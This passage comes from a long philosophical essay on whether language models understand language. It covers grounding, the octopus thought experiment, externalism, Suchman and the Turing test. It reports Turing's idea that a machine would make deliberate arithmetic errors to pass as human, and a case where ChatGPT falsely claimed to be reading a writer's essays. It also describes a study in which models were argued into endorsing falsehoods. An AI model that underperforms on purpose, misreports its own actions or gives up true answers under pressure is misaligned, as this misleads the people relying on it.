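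This answer doesn't establish that nothing in the memoriser follows the Chinese. If someone asked him in English what the story was about, he would have no idea, but if they asked in Chinese, he would explain about the hamburger. The example also relies on our intuitions about a process that no one could carry out. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 5,500 years to produce a single token. The systems reply shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese isn't enough to prove that the room lacks understanding, though it doesn't prove that the room understands.

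### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters, which the learner must look up in turn. Harnad's premises are that links to other symbols can't by themselves give a symbol meaning, and that a purely symbolic system has only such links. He concludes that its symbols mean something to the people who read them but nothing to the system, which lacks grounding, a connection between its symbols and the things they are about.

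Harnad's remedy was to connect some basic symbols to an ability to recognise things through the senses. Other words could then be learned from descriptions. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify the first zebra they see. A fairly small vocabulary grounded in the senses might therefore support a much larger one.

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) applied the grounding problem to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but after listening for a long time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

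The octopus handles small talk well. One day the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what her friend thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out, because people often respond to inventions that way. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't help.

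Their argument has the following structure:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
2. Text gives a learner only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. Therefore, a system that learns only from text has "a priori no way to learn meaning."

The conclusion of the octopus story doesn't depend on the bear. Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a chatbot's training data include the writings of many people who know about bears. Bender and Koller can accept that the advice is good and still deny that the model knows what a bear is. But the advice shows that we can't predict from their premises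 which questions a text-only system will fail.

The third premise is the most doubtful. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) both examine ways around it. The second paper observes that the octopus argument is most persuasive if causal or informational links to the world are the only way to represent it. Structural correspondence may be another way. A street map represents a town partly because its lines are arranged like the town's streets. If patterns among words match patterns among things, text may carry information about the things as well as the words.

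### Meaning as a word's role among other words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend a view of this kind in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, that is, in how the concept relates to other concepts. To understand "aunt", for example, a person has to know how aunts relate to parents, sisters and cousins. Pointing at an aunt won't teach anyone these relations, and nobody can point at a mortgage or a prime number.

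Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't determine whether a model has meanings from its training data and objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. This directly challenges Bender and Koller, who argue from the training data alone. A learning process can produce abilities that it never rewarded separately. Natural selection, for example, favoured animals only for leaving descendants, yet some of those animals can count.

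But the relations among words that make up their conceptual role don't determine which things the words refer to. Suppose we rotated all the colours of the world around the colour wheel and kept the words in place. "Orange" would still lie between "red" and "yellow", but each colour word would refer to the wrong colour.

The philosopher Diego Marconi distinguished inferential competence, the ability to reason with a word, from referential competence, the ability to apply it to the right things. Someone who has read several books about pangolins may answer hard questions about their diet but fail to recognise one at a zoo. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* draws a similar distinction using the logician Gottlob Frege's separation of a word's reference from its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in sense because they present it differently.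 The octopus argument keeps much of its force if meaning is only reference, but a model's representations may carry some meaning if sense is also part of it.

A person with only inferential competence still understands quite a lot about pangolins. They can draw conclusions about pangolins and deal with new questions, but they can't do tasks that require finding one.

### Recovering colours and directions from text

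Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether text contains the structure of colour. They used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips, and placed the chips in CIELAB, a colour space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then put each colour word into the same 366 template sentences, about objects such as skirts and fans, and extracted the word's representations from three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

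The team fitted a linear map from the models' representations to the colour space and tested it on chips left out of the fitting. They scored the map by the share of variation it explained, minus the share it explained after they shuffled the colours. BERT scored 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, each in its best layer. But simple counts of which words appear near each colour word scored between 0.70 and 0.72.

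In a second comparison, which needed no fitting, the team checked whether colours that look alike also have similar representations, using the 18 most common colour words. The correlations were modest, at most 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA with the template sentences. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also reached 0.23.

These results count against the claim that text contains no information about how the world looks. They are poor evidence that the models understand colour, because a table of word counts did nearly as well and presumably understands nothing. The linear map also relied on known colour coordinates, so the researchers supplied the connection between the words and the colours.

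Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model could make that connection itself from a few examples. They gave models small grids of zeros with a single 1, and labelled the position of the 1 with a word such as "left" or "northeast". They represented each colour by the three numbers that specify it on a screen. In the hardest test, the prompt covered only part of a domain. A model might see examples of north and east and have to name south and west, or see mostly shades of red and have to name a blue.

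The models might have seen such grids or colour codes in their training data, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. If someone points east and tells you it is north, you can work out that south must be west. A model that uses the relations between directions should be able to do this too, while one that has memorised the usual labels should do worse. In a third version, the researchers assigned the words at random, which left no relations to use.

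The smaller models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, did little better than guessing. The table gives the percentage of untaught concepts that the much larger GPT-3 named correctly on its first answer.

| Domain | True world | Rotated world | Scrambled world | Random guess within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions (left, up and so on) | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
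| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | under 1 |

GPT-3 was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, but rotation hardly affected its score and scrambling reduced it sharply. Memorised labels can't easily explain that pattern. The colour scores are harder to interpret because the scoring was generous. "Red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", which probably explains why GPT-3 reached 11% when the labels were random.

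Harnad's zebra example suggests why this result matters. If a model already has the relations between directions, grounding a few directions can ground the rest. The octopus might likewise need only a short visit to the island. However, the experiment covers very simple domains, and a grid of zeros is itself text. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* tested later models, including GPT-4, on navigation problems described in words and found their performance varied substantially with the structure of the space.

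*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that separately trained systems arrange their representations in similar ways. In one experiment it describes, Schnaus and colleagues tried to match a language model's representations of category names to a vision model's representations of images without any paired examples. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the best-fitting one was sometimes completely correct. On a standard set of images in ten categories, their unsupervised classifier reached 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

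That is a stronger result than the colour map, because nobody told the system which word went with which image. In these cases the relations were distinctive enough to establish much of the link between words and things that sceptics say requires direct contact. Other evidence in the review is much weaker. One study found an average correlation of about 0.09 between word representations and brain activity in people listening to stories. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the shared structure may come from the algorithms, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, and they reject the idea that it reveals a fundamental level of reality.

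### Reference inherited from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answer the grounding problem differently in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that we have good reason to think a model's words can refer to things because of where the words come from. Their argument draws on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's community and surroundings.

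Hilary Putnam, one of the philosophers who developed externalism in the 1970s, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still referred to elms when he used the word "elm", because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the two trees apart. Saul Kripke made a similar point about names. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still talk about Feynman, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to him. A language model learns "elm" from text by gardeners and botanists, so perhaps its word refers to elms too.

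Kripke's account includes a condition that could block this. Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that Kripke required the person who picks up a name to "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference." A sceptic can reply that models have no intentions. Putnam didn't extend his view to machines. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he compared a conversation machine without senses to an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He held that the machine's talk of apples no more referred to apples than the trail depicted Churchill. The machine got its words from English-speaking programmers, so he evidently thought that such a history wasn't enough for reference.

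Referring to something takes little understanding of it. Putnam could refer to elms while knowing hardly anything about them, and people can refer to quarks after reading one headline. So if a model's words refer, its sentences can be true or false, but the model may still understand very little of what they are about.

### Stochastic parrots and meaningful sentences

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptical position its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning." They argue that the text seems coherent because readers imagine an author with beliefs and intentions, as Weizenbaum's patient did with the psychiatrist who asked about boats.

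They also explain why the mistake can be harmful. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. A reader who sees only a fluent translation cannot tell that the author meant something else.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues propose recognising communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. Accountability is a reasonable demand to make of companies but a poor test of understanding. A company could accept liability for its chatbot without changing the model's weights, and a small child understands a good deal without being accountable for much. They also infer that a model has no picture of the world because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Piantadosi and Hill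 deny that training data can show this. Researchers still reply directly to the "stochastic parrots" slogan. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), for example, looks for abstraction based on meaning in tasks that resemble invented languages.

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) states the position more broadly, arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She classes language models among the "synthetic media generating machines". In her view, grouping them under one name with programs that play chess or predict protein shapes creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when these are separate systems built for separate purposes. This is a fair warning against crediting a chatbot with the achievements of a protein program. It has less force against one model that translates, answers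 questions and writes code, since that model's range is apparent without grouping it with other systems.

Stone and Stojnić share many of Bender's worries about chatbots but reject the claim that chatbots' sentences mean nothing. They describe three statements that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intention. Bender and her colleagues reject the first, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second.

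Their case rests partly on human mistakes. A doctor means to remind a child about a school test, but accidentally sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who carries out a medical test at four. The doctor never intended to tell the nurse anything, but the nurse can claim to have followed instructions, and it would be odd to reply that the message had no meaning. Words have a public meaning that doesn't depend on what the sender meant.

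Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics need this meaning to describe what chatbots get wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised the essays, and when she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." It then attributed lines to her that she hadn't written. The answer was false because the system hadn't retrieved the essays, but anyone who calls it false has already accepted that the sentence means something.

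A chatbot's words can mean something even if the chatbot doesn't understand them, so proof that its sentences are meaningful doesn't show that it understands. A sign at a railway station can display a meaningful and true sentence about a late train without understanding it. Stone and Stojnić themselves think chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, since developers train them to produce text that people rate highly, and this training doesn't guarantee a consistent preference for expressing any particular fact.

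### Suchman on making sense together

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman starts from conversation instead of from words and their referents. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) describes how she filmed people trying to use a complicated photocopier with a computerised help system. The system could detect only a few things, such as an open lid or a pressed button. It couldn't detect people's puzzled remarks to each other, so it often continued its instructions after they had got lost. Two people in the same situation would have noticed the trouble and sorted it out.

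In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) revisits Weizenbaum and her own earlier work, and argues that the important differences between people and machines have persisted through every change of technique. People create mutual intelligibility as they respond to whatever comes up in an open world they share. She holds that this capacity is "irreducible" to the digital input that any computer needs before it can process anything. She says she aims to demystify these systems and draw attention to the people and economic interests behind them, without belittling what the systems can do.

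She argues that understanding in conversation is something participants achieve jointly in a shared world. A computer receives only what someone has converted into digital input, and the conversion leaves out what this joint achievement depends on, so she concludes that a computer can't take a full part in it. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) make a related argument that grand claims about language models depend on the mistaken assumption that a language is a distinct and complete thing and that data can capture it completely.

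Chatbots can now deal with misunderstandings, which the photocopier couldn't do. If a user objects that an answer missed the point, the chatbot usually produces a better one. Conversation analysts call this kind of fixing of trouble in talk "repair". In his work on repair, Ole Pütz attributes the chatbot's success to its use of feedback from the user, rather than to any grasp of what is going on. But people also rely on feedback to find out that they have misunderstood. The difference would have to lie in how people and chatbots use that feedback, which a smooth repair alone can't show.

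The premise about digital input needs the most support. The photocopier failed because it had very few sensors, and engineers can add more. To show that no amount of input would be enough, Suchman would have to identify something in human interaction that can't be converted into digital input at all. People understand each other even though their nerve signals also carry limited information about the world. A more modest version of her claim is easier to defend, which is that a chatbot that receives only typed words misses pauses, glances and nearby objects, and so will misunderstand some things that anyone in the room would follow.

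### Images, actions and checked answers

The octopus argument applies to systems that learn only from text, but developers now train many models on images paired with words as well. Such a model can learn to apply "pangolin" to pictures of pangolins, which gives it some of the referential competence that Harnad's dictionary lacks. This connection between words and things is indirect, because people chose the pictures and wrote the captions, and it works better for animals than for smells or toothache.

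Many systems can also act. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts to the feedback. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets information that no author wrote for it. Training on checked answers also ties the reward to a fact, such as whether the code runs correctly. For programs and arithmetic, this connection between words and their subject matter is about as direct as possible. It is much weaker for words like "grief" or "apologise", because no program can check answers about them.

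Searle had already replied to the suggestion that a computer would understand if it had a camera and a body. He imagined himself back in the room, with some of the Chinese symbols coming from a robot's camera and others, unknown to him, moving its arms. He would have more symbols to handle and still understand none of them. If his original argument works, adding images and actions doesn't weaken it. But the systems reply applies to the robot as well, so the addition doesn't settle the disagreement between Searle and his critics.

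Doubts about intention are also largely unaffected. Stone and Stojnić conclude that when systems retrieve documents, use other programs and write out their reasoning, it becomes harder, if anything, to attribute communicative intentions to them. They argue that the same reward model still selects the output, with some extra constraints. That description doesn't fit training on checked answers very well, but a model can get better at solving equations without acquiring any intention to tell someone the answer.

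In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) adds that children learn to talk through constant exchanges with other speakers, while models mostly learn to complete text and then to earn an artificial reward. The models' knowledge of the world appears to be disembodied. He nevertheless allows that language models may understand language "in their own ways", depending on the criteria for understanding. If those criteria include a human upbringing or a human body, nothing in a model's answers could show that it understands.

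## The view that sustained, open-ended conversation is strong evidence of understanding

Examiners find out whether a student understands a poem by asking questions about it, without needing a theory of meaning. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing thought people could judge machines similarly. He dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed replacing it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which.

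The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum. The imagined player declines to write the sonnet. The player then takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764, and gives the answer 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the mistake, but later in the paper he suggests that a machine playing the game would get some arithmetic wrong on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

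A machine must pass as human to win the imitation game, so one that thought well in its own way could still lose. Turing accepted this and relied only on what a win would show. He made his case about understanding with a simpler version of the game, without the human competitor.

### Turing's oral examination

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied by imagining a sonnet-writing machine in an oral examination. He pointed out that examiners use oral examinations to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion".

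The machine's sonnet begins with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. A program could get that far by counting syllables. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which has the right rhythm. The machine agrees but objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. To say this, it has to take into account that the line is a compliment.

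The machine might have stored only the fact that people dislike winter. The examiner then gets it to agree that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial hero, reminds one of Christmas "in a way". The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and says Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that the examiner can't be serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

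Each question rules out an easy explanation of the previous answer, and a good examiner chooses the next one to rule out any trick that could have produced the answers so far. Suppose a system that understands the sonnet would handle each of the three challenges 9 times in 10, and one that doesn't would handle each 2 times in 10, regardless of how either did on the others. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5 for each successful answer and about 91 for all three, so a listener who started at even odds would become about 99% confident that the system understands the sonnet. The combined ratio for ten bland replies was only about 2.6.

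These numbers are made up, and so is the examination, since Turing wrote both parts. The dialogue has also been in print since 1950, so a language model's training data may include it and decades of commentary on it, and an examiner today would need to use a different poem.

ELIZA fails at the first question. Under the published DOCTOR rules, the program selects "your" as the keyword in the question about the spring day and discards everything after the comma. It replies "Why are you concerned over my sonnet which reads shall you compare thee to a summer's day". The suggestion about winter begins with "how", which triggers the stock reply "Why do you ask". A human examinee might also say that to stall, but the examiner would repeat the question.

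People who think conversation is good evidence can accept everything Weizenbaum concluded about ELIZA. His users were playing patients and so didn't cross-examine their therapist, and the teacher's test he preferred is close to Turing's oral examination.

### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test in a 1985 essay, republished with a postscript as *Can Machines Think?* (2004). He thought people underestimate the test "by orders of magnitude" because they imagine easy questions. One of his examples, borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, concerns a committee that denied a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence". Here "they" means the group, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared", it means the committee. Grammar doesn't settle this, so a reader has to know something about parades and why committees refuse permits. An unrestricted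 conversation can require any such knowledge without warning.

Dennett called the idea behind the test the quick-probe assumption. It holds that nothing could do well in such a conversation unless it could also do many other intelligent things. He compared it with a test for great cities, in which a visitor must be able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and lunch on a particular French fish dumpling, all on a day chosen at random. A city that has all of these almost certainly has good libraries and theatres as well, even though the dumplings aren't what makes it great.

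A small town could cheat on Dennett's test for a great city by hiring some musicians and a chef and renting a Rembrandt. Dennett knew this but wasn't troubled by it, because towns have little reason to bother. AI developers have far more reason to make their systems sound intelligent. If they train a system on the things judges look for, passing the test no longer shows much about the system's other abilities.

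A short conversation can reveal a lot about a system. If a judge picks questions at random from all those a knowledgeable person could answer, and the system can answer a share *p* of them, it will answer *n* in a row correctly with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Share of questions the system can handle | Chance of answering 5 in a row | 20 in a row | 50 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | about 1 in a million | practically none |
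| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Twenty random questions will almost certainly expose a system that can handle only half of the questions a judge might ask. Fifty will usually miss a system that fails on one in a hundred, but many people who understand a subject have gaps that size too. These odds assume that the questions are random, but judges tend to ask what people usually ask, which is what a language model's training data cover best. Dennett's argument therefore requires a judge who deliberately looks for gaps.

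Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, reported Dennett's conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions are everywhere. The annual Loebner Prize contest later provided examples of such weakened tests. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the contest's design prevented any useful outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that simple lines of questioning easily exposed the programs entered over a decade.

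Even a strong performance doesn't logically prove understanding. Monkeys at typewriters could produce a sensible conversation by luck, and a machine could produce one by looking up a stored reply to everything a judge might type. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, concedes this but argues that passing the test can be overwhelming statistical evidence of a general ability to converse. He claims to have shown only that one well-known objection fails, not that this ability is enough for intelligence.

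Shieber also explains why critics and defenders of the test exasperate each other. Critics think of intelligence as something like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a person can have the symptoms without the germ. Defenders think of it as something like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted with you in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is faking it. If understanding is an ability, it is more like Pietro's Italian than like a cold. But Pietro could fake an hour's conversation if he knew in advance what you were going to say. A conversation is only a sample of what he can do, and its strength as evidence depends on how hard it was to prepare for.

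### When a machine passes, who has failed?

Dennett wrote his essay to show how unlikely it was that any computer would ever pass the Turing test, and he took this difficulty as a sign of the test's strength. Interrogators have since judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, in a test that Erika Johnson describes for the University of California. Anyone who agreed with Dennett now has to decide whether the model understands or the judges asked the wrong questions.

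Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford anticipated this problem in 1995. As *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports, they objected that a pass leaves it unclear what the test has measured, because the machine may be intelligent or the interrogator may not have been clever enough to ask anything informative. They also complained that the test rewards successful deception and that people can fail it under some conditions.

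Their first complaint is serious because it lets sceptics blame every success on soft questions and enthusiasts blame every failure on trick questions. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that some people infer from a pass that language models think, others accept the pass but deny that the models are intelligent, and others deny that the models have passed. The dispute is easier to settle if both sides agree on the judges, the time allowed and the kinds of question before they see any answers.

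Turing's forecast has encouraged easier versions of the test. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He was predicting what computers would be able to do, and he didn't say that five minutes with an average interrogator would be enough to establish understanding. The examiner in his sonnet example is more skilled than an average interrogator.

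In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett rejects the common complaint that Turing confused thinking with behaviour. He argues that thinking, whatever it is, should have observable effects, and he compares Turing's test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it plain whether the ball went through. The comparison works better for questions with checkable answers than for an oral examination, where two examiners can hear the same answer and disagree about whether it shows insight or good preparation.

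### The argument from other minds

Turing also replied to Jefferson that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure a person thinks is to be that person. We would each have to doubt everyone else. People avoid this, Turing wrote, through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that in practice people judge each other to be conscious after very short interactions, perhaps only a few seconds.

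The argument applies to understanding as well as consciousness. You have never inspected your doctor's grasp of medicine directly, so you judge it by what the doctor says and does. If you accept that evidence from a person, you need a reason to reject it from a machine.

Our evidence that other people understand includes more than conversation. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* points out that we credit people with thought first because they are visibly human, and only then because they respond coherently. Each of us also knows that we usually understand what we are saying. Other people have brains like ours, so understanding probably explains what they say too. A language model, however, is built differently and has a different history.

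This is a good reason to start with a lower probability that a machine has a mind of any kind. It matters less when the question is whether the machine understands a particular subject. Every student in a physics class has a human brain, but only some of them understand entropy, and their teacher finds out which ones by asking questions. We can infer from shared biology that a stranger probably understands something, but not whether they understand a particular document, such as a lease.

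A more troublesome difference is that pretraining rewards language models for reproducing the kind of text that people who understand things write, which is what a judge looks for. A student can also pick up the vocabulary and the confident tone without understanding the physics. But teachers know roughly how much a student can memorise, and they know from experience that students who can explain a theorem can usually apply it. Nobody can assume the same of a network trained on trillions of tokens, so the same examination mark may be much weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student.

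Teachers deal with memorisation by setting problems that weren't in the notes, and people testing language models can do the same. A physicist's tone is easy to imitate, but the more unfamiliar the problem, the harder it is to produce a physicist's correct answer without working it out. The learning objection therefore removes most of the value of standard questions as evidence of understanding, but much less of the value of searching ones. The remaining problem is practical, since models are trained on so much text that it is hard to be sure a question is new.

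### Current defenders

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a continuing split between people who attribute the models' performance to human-like capacities and those who attribute it to shallow pattern matching. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan is firmly in the first group. His commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* responds to linguists who faulted the models for failing to draw the tree structure of a difficult sentence in a particular theory's notation. Lupyan answers that his five-year-old can't draw one either but is still a highly competent user of language. "What counts is use!" he writes. By use he means things like working out what people think from what they say, telling others one's goals so that they can help, and persuading them.

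The point about the five-year-old is sound. People who use a language well often can't state its rules, and it would be odd to ask more of a machine. But the critics who say that models handle form without meaning aren't asking models to explain grammar. They can accept that models use language in some sense and still deny that models understand it. Lupyan has to show that using language in that sense requires understanding.

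Lupyan describes a related informal experiment in which he asked people and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". The participants then rated the sentences and guessed who had written each one. The ratings were about the same for both. A simple program that put random words into grammatical slots would probably do well too, so success at this task may not require recognising meaning. More interestingly, in Lupyan's preliminary tests, base models struggled to produce truly meaningless sentences, and the ability seemed to appear after further training on a small set of examples that included no judgements of grammar.

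Lupyan also asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are all "credulous dolts" who can't tell competent language from parroting. Users needn't be dolts to misjudge the program, since Weizenbaum explained how sensible people come to credit a program with too much understanding. The number of users shows that people find the answers useful. That usefulness is better evidence of understanding when it doesn't depend on users' impressions, for example when the code they asked for runs.

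Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. The four San Diego researchers come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. According to Johnson's account, they define general intelligence by its breadth across fields and its depth within them. They consider three levels of evidence rather than relying on a single test. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels.

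Judging a model by the problems it solves as well as by its conversation resembles how people judge one another, and it makes the case for understanding much stronger than a chat alone could. A charitable listener can read continuity into a conversation but can't read a correct solution into a failed attempt at an olympiad problem. The argument then rests more on the solved problems than on the fluent talk in which the model presents them, because the solutions are better evidence.

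Some of their replies to objections are weaker. They answer the objection that language models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. This shows that a thinker doesn't need to be able to move, but Hawking grew up walking around and handling things. A critic who thinks words get their meaning from such experience can accept that Hawking understood what he said and still doubt that a language model does.

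They also respond to the complaint that models state falsehoods, pointing out that people have false memories and biases. Mistakes alone don't rule out understanding, but their pattern can matter. A person who misremembers an essay has usually read it, whereas ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of essays it had never retrieved, a mistake few honest people make.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which argues that systems such as ChatGPT are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents" with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They oppose starting from low-level computational details, and say that remarks such as "a model just predicts the next token" commit the "Just an X" fallacy. One could equally say that a brain is just cells exchanging chemicals, but that wouldn't show whether the person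 understands Italian.

They start from what the systems visibly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They then argue that mental capacities are connected, so that answering a question implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. They conclude that if ChatGPT answers questions, it also has knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

Much depends on what we grant in that opening step. People normally ask a question because they want to know something, but we shouldn't conclude from DOCTOR's questions that it wanted to know who else took care of its user. Cappelen and Dever can reasonably reply that DOCTOR lacked the rest of the network, since it did nothing with the answer. But then a single exchange isn't enough to establish that a system is "answering" a question. We first have to check whether it has the surrounding abilities.

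Stone and Stojnić consider this an interesting and important programme but don't accept its conclusion. Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT means what it says. Stone and Stojnić reply with the case of the doctor's misdirected message, which was meaningful although the doctor didn't mean it. They agree with Cappelen and Dever that philosophers have built human assumptions into their theories of language and mind. But they agree with the critics that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a habit of treating things as human, and Cappelen and Dever's starting observations are judgements of that kind.

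### What the view predicts

If conversation is strong evidence of understanding, a model that explains an idea well should usually be able to apply it to a case the examiner has just invented. Its answers should depend on what a question means, not how it is worded. Experts who question it for several hours should find it about as convincing as strangers who question it for five minutes. Mistakes about obscure facts or in long calculations would be only weak evidence against the view, because people who understand a subject make them too. Much stronger evidence against it would be a model that correctly explained why "a spring day" doesn't scan but couldn't tell whether the next line did, or one whose answers stopped making sense whenever a judge raised an unfamiliar topic.

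A model should also be able to hold a position for good reasons. Turing's imaginary machine did this when the examiner used its concession about Christmas against it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried similar pressure on real models. They chose five false statements, such as that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5, waited for the model to correct each one, and then argued back without offering evidence on the point itself. They appealed to friendship, raised general doubts about knowledge, exploited earlier concessions, and argued about the argument. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

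Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Some models abandoned correct answers surprisingly easily. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers established that they and the model were friends, and that friends trust each other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o stated that the Earth is flat after the researchers pressed them on relying on scientific sources they couldn't check. Some of the newer models held out longer and resisted tactics that had worked before, but other tactics could still change their answers.

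That counts somewhat against the view, because few people who understand arithmetic would give up 2 + 2 = 4 in a debate about certainty. It doesn't show how often the models give in, because the researchers were looking for any route that worked and the conversations they describe are selected examples. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these commitments didn't behave like core beliefs under the conditions they tested.

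A defender might say that the models were just being agreeable, as people sometimes are with friends, since human raters tend to reward agreement. But someone who infers a model's beliefs from what it says can't dismiss these statements without independent evidence of what it believes. A further question in the same conversation could provide some. For example, a person who agreed that Barcelona is Spain's capital just to keep the peace will still send a friend to Madrid to visit the Spanish parliament. A judge could test the model by asking it for directions to the parliament.

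## The view that fluency settles little until the process behind it is known

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that a performance can mislead us about the performer until we know how he produced it. In his example, Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, moving second on one board and first on the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. On this view, the same fluent answer may or may not express understanding, depending on the process behind it.

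Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies don't count as intelligent. He doesn't share Searle's view that no program could understand anything just by running. If engineers ever build an intelligent machine, he writes, they will presumably give it ways to learn and solve problems, and its intelligence will then be its own. He also imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason.

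### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's target is the idea that being intelligent, by which he means having thought or reason, just is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He describes a machine that has this capacity and, he argues, no intelligence:

1. Programmers consider every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because there are only so many words and so much time.
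2. They keep the sequences in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
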